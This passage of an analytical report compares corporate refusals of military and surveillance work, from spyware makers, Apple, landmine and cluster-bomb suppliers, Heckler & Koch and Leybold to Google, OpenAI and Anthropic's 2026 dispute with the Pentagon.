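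Spyware makers often say that they don't monitor whom their customers target, a claim that Third Way finds hard to believe. They have a legitimate reason not to monitor, since few intelligence agencies would let a foreign company see their investigations. But it also lets them avoid finding misuse that they would have to act on. A company could require independent access to its customers' records before selling to them, but it would lose business to sellers that didn't.

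A spyware maker loses money when it drops a customer, while misuse mostly harms other people, so it has a financial reason to act only when the misuse is about to become public. Public exposure also makes its promises about customers look better enforced than they are, because outsiders rarely hear about cases where nobody complained.

### Apple and the FBI

Apple made a different kind of refusal in 2016. The FBI couldn't unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. On 16 February a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. The magistrate relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

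Apple had already given investigators data from its own servers. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote that the government was now asking for "something we consider too dangerous to create". Apple's lawyers argued that the old law didn't give a court the power to demand this, and that forcing engineers to write code against the company's beliefs violated its freedom of speech. They estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, a trivial direct cost for Apple.

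The government said it wanted access to one phone, but Apple's practical argument was that other courts would demand the same software once it existed. This fear was reasonable, since the Manhattan district attorney said he had about 175 locked devices waiting. In February 2016, Apple could tell him that it didn't have the tool, but if it had written the tool for the FBI, it would have needed another reason to refuse him.

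The case ended without a ruling on appeal, so nobody found out whether Apple would have defied a final order from the Supreme Court. The day before a hearing in March, the government said an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it reported success and dropped its request. Apple had held to its refusal, but the FBI got the data through another supplier.

#### Britain's demands

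Apple's position was easier to defend because in 2014 it had changed its software so that it could no longer extract data from locked iPhones, which it had previously done for the police under court orders. In December 2022 it extended this approach to online storage with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple holds no key to most of a user's stored data. Reuters had reported in 2020 that Apple dropped an earlier version of this plan after the FBI complained, so Apple's record is less consistent than its public statements suggest.

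In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to make such data available, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. In February Apple withdrew the setting from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal. Apple said it had never built a back door or master key and never would. American officials also objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October newspapers reported that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users.

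Apple's refusal held in one sense, because it didn't build a way into the protected data. But British users lost the protection, and Apple can now read most of the data they store with it and must hand that data over when the law requires. Even if a government can't make a company build a tool for breaking into a product, it may be able to make the company withdraw the product.

### Is it easier to refuse a product than to restrict its use?

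Apple could keep its promise by controlling its own engineers, but a spyware maker can keep its promise only if every customer behaves, every year. NSO said in 2021 that it had 60 customers. If each had an independent 1% chance of seriously misusing the product in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, in one year and about 95% over five years. Better vetting would lower these figures, but a company with many customers would have to vet them extraordinarily well to keep its promise.

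Apple's refusal is somewhat less impressive than this comparison suggests, because refusing the FBI suited its business. Apple earns its money from phones, and its customers like to hear that nobody can read their messages, whereas spyware makers are paid by the agencies they would have to turn away. If Apple sold a surveillance tool, it might find the tool's use just as hard to police. A company avoids that problem if it never builds the tool.

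Refusing to build a technology prevents its good uses along with the bad. Spyware has probably helped to catch some dangerous people, and the world would lose that benefit if every company refused to make it. Restricting use is a sensible aim if somebody can check that customers obey the restrictions. AI companies that allow some military uses of their models and forbid others are relying on such restrictions, and they too may be unable to see what a secretive customer does.

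| Question | Hacking Team | NSO Group | Paragon | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did keeping the promise cost? | Sales to governments with poor records | By its own account, about $20 million for each client it dropped | The Italian contracts, and perhaps part of the sale price | Little in money, but a public fight with the FBI and a withdrawn feature in Britain |
| Were rivals bound? | Only by export rules, which varied by country | Israeli rivals were, by export licensing; many foreign ones were not | As for NSO while it was Israeli-owned, and American rules now matter too | The 2016 order named only Apple; British law can reach other firms |
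| Who could notice a breach? | Researchers, then everyone after the leak | Citizen Lab, Amnesty and the owners of apps such as WhatsApp | The same groups, but Paragon itself needed the customer's help | Apple's engineers, and perhaps outside security researchers |
| What did a breach cost? | Bad publicity, then its general export licence | Blacklisting, lost business and about $4 million in damages | Bad publicity, with no sign that it stopped the company's growth | Probably the trust of customers who buy its phones for privacy |
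| Who could change the promise? | Management and, after 2019, a new owner | Management and a succession of owners | Management and its American owners | Management, unless a court or government compels it |

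## Arms makers that gave up a weapon or a market

The spyware makers promised to choose their government customers carefully. Some arms makers have gone further and stopped making a weapon altogether, or stopped selling to whole groups of countries. This can put them at odds with the government that licenses their exports, which may also be their biggest customer and may want the weapon. Campaigners for arms treaties hope that stigma can outweigh this pressure. If most countries treat a weapon as shameful, the harm to a company's reputation from making it may outweigh the earnings, even if the company's own country never signed the treaty.

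### Antipersonnel mines

Antipersonnel mines explode when somebody steps on or disturbs them, sometimes decades after the fighting has ended. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) traces the first refusal by an American company to supply parts for these mines to a film from Cambodia in 1995, in which a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opened a Chinese mine and revealed a Motorola chip. Motorola began to investigate its exports. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told the company that its parts were in American mines too, and an internal audit confirmed it. That July Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its plants a 40-page compliance manual.

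Human Rights Watch wrote to 47 companies it had linked to American landmines, mainly through Pentagon data and invoices from a court case. It warned them that campaigners would publicise their names and call on shareholders to act. Seventeen companies, including Motorola, renounced the business, 17 declined in writing and 13 sent no written reply.

Many of the companies that agreed copied Motorola's wording, and some took practical steps. Plastic Products, a Minnesota firm, told its customer that it would stop moulding mine parts and return the tooling. Dyno Nobel at first reserved the right to supply parts in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. But the Norwegian state was its majority shareholder, and Norway had banned mine production. Norwegian reporters asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get around the ban, and Dyno Nobel dropped the reservation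 within days.

The companies that declined to renounce mines gave various reasons. Alliant Techsystems, the largest contractor, thought campaigners should stigmatise governments that broke international law, not responsible American firms. CAPCO said it would support the country's need for self-destructing mines as long as the government thought them necessary. Quantic called these "political decisions" and wished the campaign luck with public officials. Raytheon had already sold the part of its business that supplied mines, but said it didn't generally renounce lines of business. AAI wrote that it had no intention of making mines, then asked Human Rights Watch not to list it among the companies that had renounced them.

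#### What the mine pledges cost

The companies gave up very little. Human Rights Watch found no American company that appeared to earn a significant share of its income from mines. The Pentagon's last mine contracts had ended by November 1996, and it had no plans to buy more mines before 2005. Multinational Monitor reported that American stockpiles were full, so the pledges concerned only future production.

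Alliant, the company with the most to lose, did not renounce the mine business, and neither did its subsidiary Accudyne. Human Rights Watch's state-by-state figures add up to about $1 billion in Pentagon contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines from 1985 to 1995. Alliant and Accudyne won about $486 million of that.

The word "knowingly" limited the pledges further. Vishay, which made ordinary electronic components, said it often didn't know who the final customer was or what the parts were for. Such a company could keep Motorola's promise even if its parts reached mine factories through distributors.

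The first pledges came before governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, so the treaty can't have caused them directly, although the campaign for it was already under way. The treaty prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. The United States stayed out after other countries rejected five amendments it had proposed, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. In its first years, the treaty did little to win over the remaining American companies. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that the group wrote again in April 2000 to 27 companies that had not renounced mines. Three letters came back undelivered, and of the other 24 companies only Quantic had changed its mind.

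It may have done more to influence their customer, the Pentagon, which bought no new antipersonnel mines between 1996 and 2000, though it had not banned their production. The Army did buy 13,000 antitank mines for Volcano, a system that had previously mixed them with antipersonnel mines. While the government wasn't ordering antipersonnel mines, it made little difference which suppliers had made a promise.

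Changes of ownership soon complicated the promises too. Raytheon bought the defence business of Hughes Aircraft in 1997, and Vishay took control of Siliconix in 1998. Hughes and Siliconix had renounced mines, but both buyers had declined to make the same pledge. Motorola, which had made the best-known promise, later spun off its chip businesses and no longer makes the parts the promise covered. There were no new orders, so nobody found out whether the new owners considered themselves bound.

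### Textron and the cluster bomb

Textron, an aerospace company in Rhode Island, was the last American maker of cluster bombs. Its Sensor Fuzed Weapon scatters smaller munitions over an area, and any that fail to explode can kill civilians later. A 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, but the United States refused to sign it.

Textron gave up the weapon after several months of political opposition in Washington. Researchers had found remnants of it in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was using it. In May 2016 the US government blocked further transfers to Saudi Arabia. On 16 June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to suspend the transfers by law, by 216 votes to 204, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). On 30 August Textron announced that it would stop production.

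Textron stopped making cluster bombs without saying the weapon was wrong. A spokesman called it "smart, reliable" and lawful, and blamed reduced orders, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). The company told regulators in a filing that the "current political environment" had made it hard to get export approvals, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*. Sales had depended on foreign customers, whose purchases needed approval from both the executive branch and Congress, according to Bruno's *Textron Kills War-driven Sensor-Fuzed Weapon In Restructuring*. The reduced orders and the difficulty getting approvals are closely connected, because orders will fall if buyers expect Washington to block them.

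Campaigners also credited investors. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* counted 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in the company. That figure covers Textron's whole business, including its aircraft, so far less than that depended on the bomb. But exclusion lists are effective against a company like Textron because an investor that objects to one weapon has to avoid all the company's shares. The Dutch peace organisation PAX quoted a financial analyst, Carter Copeland, who thought that doubts about Textron's position on weapons treaties had mattered to many European investors.

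Suppose exclusion lists lower the share price of a $10 billion company by 1%, which costs its shareholders $100 million. A weapon that earns the company $8 million a year is worth about $80 million at a discount rate of 10%, so the shareholders would be better off without it, even though it is legal and profitable. If the same weapon were the only product of an $80 million company, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $800,000, and the company would keep making it. Investor pressure therefore probably works better on a conglomerate than on a specialist, though it is unclear whether exclusion lists lowered Textron's share price.

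Blocked exports were probably the main reason for Textron's decision, since they came just before it and the company cited them. Stigma also played a part, because the treaty and the campaign had made the exports controversial, but it affected the decision more through Congress and the White House than through moral concern within the company.

Textron had two orders left to complete, according to Inside Defense, and made its last delivery by July 2017. It expected restructuring charges of $110–140 million, largely because of its decision to stop making the weapon, according to Defense Daily's *Textron To Take Restructuring Charge, Stop Production Of Sensor Fuzed Weapon*. Textron could legally start again, but it would have to rebuild a production line it had paid to close. Having to rebuild the line is probably a stronger obstacle than the company's statement, which made no promise about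 the future.

Textron's main supplier also stopped. Orbital ATK, which was Alliant Techsystems before a merger, made its last delivery of a key component in 2016, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Northrop Grumman then bought Orbital ATK and inherited a contract to test the shelf life of the government's cluster munitions. In January 2021 it announced that it would give up that work too. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021) attributes the decision to the spreading stigma against these weapons. The new owner thus extended the refusal from production to testing.

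### Heckler & Koch's green countries

Heckler & Koch, a German maker of rifles and pistols, kept its products but stopped selling to some customers when it was already in legal trouble. In 2015 German prosecutors charged former employees over rifles that had reached parts of Mexico to which Germany hadn't allowed exports. A court in Stuttgart convicted two of them in 2019 and ordered the company to pay about €3.7 million.

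The new policy became public in November 2016, when an unnamed manager told a news agency that the company would supply only countries that were democratic, not corrupt, and in NATO or close to it, according to the German broadcaster DW. The policy excluded Saudi Arabia, Mexico, India and Turkey, although Turkey belongs to NATO. Activists doubted that an anonymous pledge meant much. The manager said that permits for such countries had become hard to get and that the company wanted a better image, according to The Independent.

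The company then put the policy in its annual report, with more precise tests. According to Truthdig's *German Gun-Maker Won’t Sell Weapons in War Zones*, a "green" country had to belong to NATO or count as equivalent, as Japan and Switzerland did, and score well enough on published indices of corruption and democracy. Outsiders compile both indices, so the company can't declare a customer democratic itself, as Paragon could with its undefined "global democracies". But the company can still change the pass mark or drop the tests.

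The policy was still in force in February 2025, after more than eight years. In its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2025), Heckler & Koch described the green-countries strategy as a voluntary restriction beyond what German law required. The entry also discusses a planned law that would have made arms export rules stricter. The governing coalition collapsed before passing it.

Heckler & Koch was close to bankruptcy when it adopted this policy. The argument from competition would predict trouble, because a struggling company might be expected to take any legal order it can get. By August 2026 the company was making record profits, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Heckler & Koch macht so viel Gewinn wie noch nie* (2026). Heckler & Koch (2026) attributed its growth to strong demand from NATO and other partner states. The policy cost little at first because Germany was already blocking many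 of the sales, and it costs little now because the approved customers are buying so much. The company is expanding its factory in Oberndorf. If NATO orders fall once the new capacity is ready, it will have idle machines and a much stronger reason to reconsider selling to the countries it gave up.

### Leybold's nuclear charter

Leybold is a German company that makes vacuum pumps and in the 1990s also made furnaces. This equipment has many civilian uses but can also help a country enrich uranium or shape it for a bomb. Refusing to make it would have been pointless, so the company had to refuse particular buyers.

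In the 1970s and 1980s Leybold supplied the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors linked two of its welding machines to Iraq's secret effort to enrich uranium. According to *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993), they first suspected that the machines had special fittings for the work, which would have meant that Leybold knew their purpose, but later accepted its denial as plausible. The evidence about a foundry that Iraq considered buying in the mid-1980s is more incriminating. An Iraqi negotiator's trip report indicates that Leybold officials knew the foundry was for making uranium metal for weapons, according to *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002). Leybold denied knowingly helping any weapons programme, and American and German investigations led to no successful prosecutions.

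Leybold had already lost business in Japan and the United States because of the bad publicity. It installed new managers in October 1990, dismissed some staff and set up an export control office in May 1991. In March 1992 its board announced a charter that ranked preventing the spread of nuclear weapons above commercial interests. The company would refuse even a legal export if it had reason to believe that the buyer would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles to carry them.

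Leybold enforced the charter with unusual thoroughness. Staff had to fill in a form at each stage of a sale, from the first enquiry to shipment. One form had 26 questions, such as whether the buyer offered suspiciously good terms or kept Leybold's engineers out of parts of the plant. Nothing could leave the warehouse without the export office's signature, and employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases. In one, Leybold rejected an Indian order, then rejected the same order when it came from a trading company in Bangkok and again when it came from a firm in Moscow.

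Two refusals in 1992 seriously tested the charter. Leybold told an Israeli nuclear research centre it would stop supplying spare parts for about 100 pumps it had sold there over 20 years, though German law allowed the sale. The centre replied that no other supplier had compatible heating elements and that some of its pumps might soon stop for good. Leybold also refused to start up a furnace it had delivered to an Indian nuclear fuel plant. India threatened to reconsider all its business with the company, and Leybold eventually paid a substantial penalty for breaking the contract. American officials had strongly advised against doing the work, so the company wasn't acting entirely alone.

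Albright estimates the total cost at tens of millions of marks in lost business, which Leybold expected to make up elsewhere. The company was also trying to win back customers it had lost through the scandal, so the charter was partly meant to repair its reputation. Even so, few companies in any industry have left such clear evidence of turning down legal sales.

Leybold also consulted German and American officials about doubtful orders and wouldn't complete one if either government kept raising questions. Giving outsiders a say reduces the bias DuPont had in judging whether its own condition was met. But it works only if the officials share what they know, and Leybold found that much of the information about suspicious buyers was classified.

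The promise has lasted. Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017), a form that its customers must sign, refers to a charter still "in force" and covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. By then the company had new owners, and it now belongs to the Atlas Copco Group, according to Leybold's *Human Rights Policy*. The promise probably survived because the company had built it into everyday procedures, which a new owner has no particular reason to remove. However, a company can keep using a form after it has become less vigilant, and there is much less public evidence of how strictly Leybold applies the charter today than there was in 1993.

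| Question | American mine parts | Textron | Heckler & Koch | Leybold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did refusing cost? | Possible future orders, a small part of most companies' income | A weapon whose foreign buyers struggled to get approval, plus the cost of closing the line | Markets for which German permits were already hard to get | Tens of millions of marks in sales, and a penalty paid to an Indian customer |
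| Were rivals bound? | Not in the United States, but treaty members banned production | It had no American rivals left, and treaty members banned production | Only by their own countries' export rules | Only by export laws, which were weaker than the charter |
| Who could notice a breach? | Readers of Pentagon contracts, though ordinary chips are hard to trace | Anyone who followed American arms sales | German licensing officials, or reporters who found the rifles | Its own export office, licensing officials and weapons inspectors |
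| What did a breach cost? | A public campaign and shareholder pressure | Criticism, and exclusion by some investors | Damage to an image it was trying to repair | Another scandal, and dismissal for the staff responsible |
| Who could change the promise? | Management or a new owner | Management | Management, within German export law | The board or a new owner |

### When governments wanted the weapons again

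After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some governments began to see antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions as necessary. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to produce antipersonnel mines. The countries most worried about a Russian attack were the first to leave, so the stigma against mines did least to restrain governments that saw a strong military need for them.

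Some European investors also relaxed their rules on arms companies at about the time AI companies were returning to defence work. Allianz Global Investors, for example, opened some of its sustainability funds to more military suppliers in 2025. But these changes mostly concerned conventional arms and the nuclear weapons of recognised nuclear powers. Investors that readmitted tank makers often still excluded makers of mines and cluster bombs, so the pressure Textron faced has weakened less than the headlines suggest.

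No company that renounced mines in the 1990s is publicly known to have resumed making them, and there are no reports that Textron has restarted production of its cluster bomb. This mildly supports the view that stigma lasts, but the companies have had little reason to go back. When the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, it took them from existing stocks and didn't need a manufacturer's consent. European governments can turn to state-owned firms and other producers that never promised to stop. As with embryo editing, the companies that refused can keep refusing while others begin production.

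## AI companies' refusals of military and surveillance work

AI companies have had to refuse a customer that badly wanted their product, whereas most of the arms makers that gave up mines or cluster bombs did so when the Pentagon wasn't ordering any. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each ruled out some military uses of AI, but Google and OpenAI later withdrew much of what they had promised. Anthropic kept two narrow exclusions, and the US government responded by trying to shut it out of federal business.

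### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google supplied software for it, and said the software only flagged images for humans to review. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In early June the head of Google's cloud division told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

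Google's Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Leaked emails showed managers hoping for as much as $250 million a year, but even that was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Losing skilled engineers could easily have cost more, so giving up the contract was probably in Google's interest.

The list of exclusions that Pichai published a week later went well beyond Maven, but every item had a qualification.

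| Google would not pursue | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Google could go ahead if it thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risks |
| Weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to | General software that an army also uses for fighting |
| Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Any surveillance that Google considered normal |
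| Technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Most lawful military work |

The list probably would not have ruled out Maven itself, since software that labels images isn't mainly meant to injure anyone. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the security approvals it needed. It then moved steadily back toward such work. In 2021 it won a share of a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, and in 2022 it became one of four companies sharing Pentagon cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Neither contract clearly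 broke its principles, because customers can use general cloud services to store payroll records as well as target lists. When employees held sit-ins over the Israeli contract in 2024, Google fired dozens of them.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI in an increasingly complex world. They believed that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The new principles still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they ruled out no specific uses.

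This argument is about competition between countries, so it doesn't explain why Google in particular had to help when several American companies were already willing. Google also had a commercial motive, because the military market had grown enormously since 2018. The removal came 15 days after President Trump returned to office, though Google didn't mention this as a reason.

Google has since become one of the military's main AI suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. Daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5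 million* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon also announced agreements on classified networks with eight companies, including Google.

Some employees still object. A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June and said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026). Researchers left Google DeepMind later in the year, EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. But Google has kept the contracts, whereas in 2018 it gave one up within about two months of the employees' letter.

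### OpenAI's deleted ban

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase in a general rewrite. The public learned of the change from The Intercept. The new policies still prohibited using the models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said that it wanted simpler rules and that the old wording had made it unclear whether useful work was allowed, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency.

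That was a fair point, because a ban on military use covers an army doctor as well as a bomber crew. But the change replaced a ban on a kind of customer with a ban on certain purposes, which is harder to check. OpenAI soon took on military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

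The Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a user's request, according to records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it finally signed, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). The request makes sense for a military customer, since a commercial model may decline to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal officer. It also shows that a company can give up a refusal without changing its published policy, by training its model to comply.

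### Anthropic and the demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic had taken on military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

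In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that mistakes would be grave. It objected to surveillance partly because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not protect people much.

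On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the language. If it refused, he would bar it from military business as a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it supply Claude without the company's restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

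The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

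#### The government's case

The government first appeals to democratic control, as critics of Apple and the drug makers did. It argues that if a supplier adds its own prohibitions, unelected people help decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its demand could still matter, because nobody can foresee every case. A missile defence system may have to fire faster than a person can decide, and a search aimed at foreign spies may sweep in Americans' messages. Somebody has to judge whether the exclusions cover such cases. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon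 to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to seek that permission during an attack.

The Pentagon also depends on Anthropic because it has to keep replacing old models with better ones, and Anthropic decides how to train each new version. Nobody can fully inspect a model, so tests may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Two of the three appeal judges raised this at the hearing in May, and one of them called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On this view, a supplier's good intentions don't reduce the risk and may increase it, because a supplier that sincerely believes a use is wrong has a motive to train its models against that use.

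Most of this is a strong case for buying AI from another company. Anthropic didn't dispute the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. The case for treating Anthropic as a threat is weaker. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The government's conduct also seemed inconsistent with seriously fearing the company. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about contract wording, saying "we are very close here". In April several agencies were working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

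#### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned each to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

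| | California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
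| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, since Anthropic got a chance to respond later |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Both accepted that the Constitution protects a company's criticism of the government, but the appeals ruling allows the government to exclude a company for refusing a contract term, even when the refusal reflects the company's views.

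Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat. The technology trade body CCIA similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records suggested a narrower purpose.

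On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

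### What the rivals accepted

The Pentagon quickly found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to move the rest by October. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

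The rivals' terms are less clear than the speed of their arrival.

| Company | What it reportedly accepted |
|---|---|
| xAI | All lawful uses, with no exclusions that it has made public |
| OpenAI | Lawful uses. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force |
| Google | Lawful uses, excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons |
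| Anthropic | Most lawful uses, but not the two it excluded |

Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026) attributes its account of Google's terms to the Japanese news agency Kyodo and notes that the details of the agreement were not public. If the account is accurate, the Pentagon gave Google roughly the terms it had punished Anthropic for requesting.

The rivals' clauses may leave the government to decide what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Such clauses would forbid little that the law doesn't already forbid, and the companies would have no say in disputed cases. Amodei seems to have thought this of OpenAI's deal, because he called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. But he had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Alternatively, the terms may have been similar and the Pentagon may have just distrusted Anthropic, which would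 fit Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of the company. Nobody can decide between these explanations without seeing the full contracts.

Anthropic's refusal had some influence on its competitors. Altman and Google would have had less reason to mention the two exclusions if Anthropic had not made them famous. But other companies replaced almost all of the Pentagon's lost access to powerful AI within about seven months.

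### How much the exclusions covered

Critics said Anthropic had refused very little. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. They also prohibited weapons that select and attack targets without a human, but Claude could still suggest targets for an officer to approve, and a hurried officer may approve nearly everything. The company said its position on autonomous weapons reflected its judgment of what current models could safely do, so it had not objected to such weapons on principle.

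A further criticism is that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the military respected even these limits. The exclusions existed only in a contract, and the California district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to press reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court, the company raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about its technology's role. Newspapers later reported that the military had used Claude in strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. It did so through a targeting system that Palantir had built for Maven, the project Google had abandoned. Anthropic's own records could not have shown what Claude contributed to any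 particular strike.

The spyware makers had this problem too, but AI companies may also take a risk when they ask how their products are used. The Pentagon cited Anthropic's question about the January operation as evidence that the company was unreliable, even though Amodei had confirmed that it did not object to the use of its technology. If a supplier's questions can count against it, suppliers will ask fewer of them, and breaches of their terms will be even less likely to be discovered.

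One defence of Anthropic's narrow exclusions is that they covered the uses it thought most dangerous while letting it sell the military nearly everything else, so it could afford to keep them. It might have abandoned a broader refusal, such as OpenAI's old ban, before anyone tested it.

### How a government can put pressure on a company

The mildest way a government can pressure a company is to end its contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of the roughly $10 billion in revenue that Amodei gave for 2025. Losing 1% of revenue would force few companies to abandon something they cared about.

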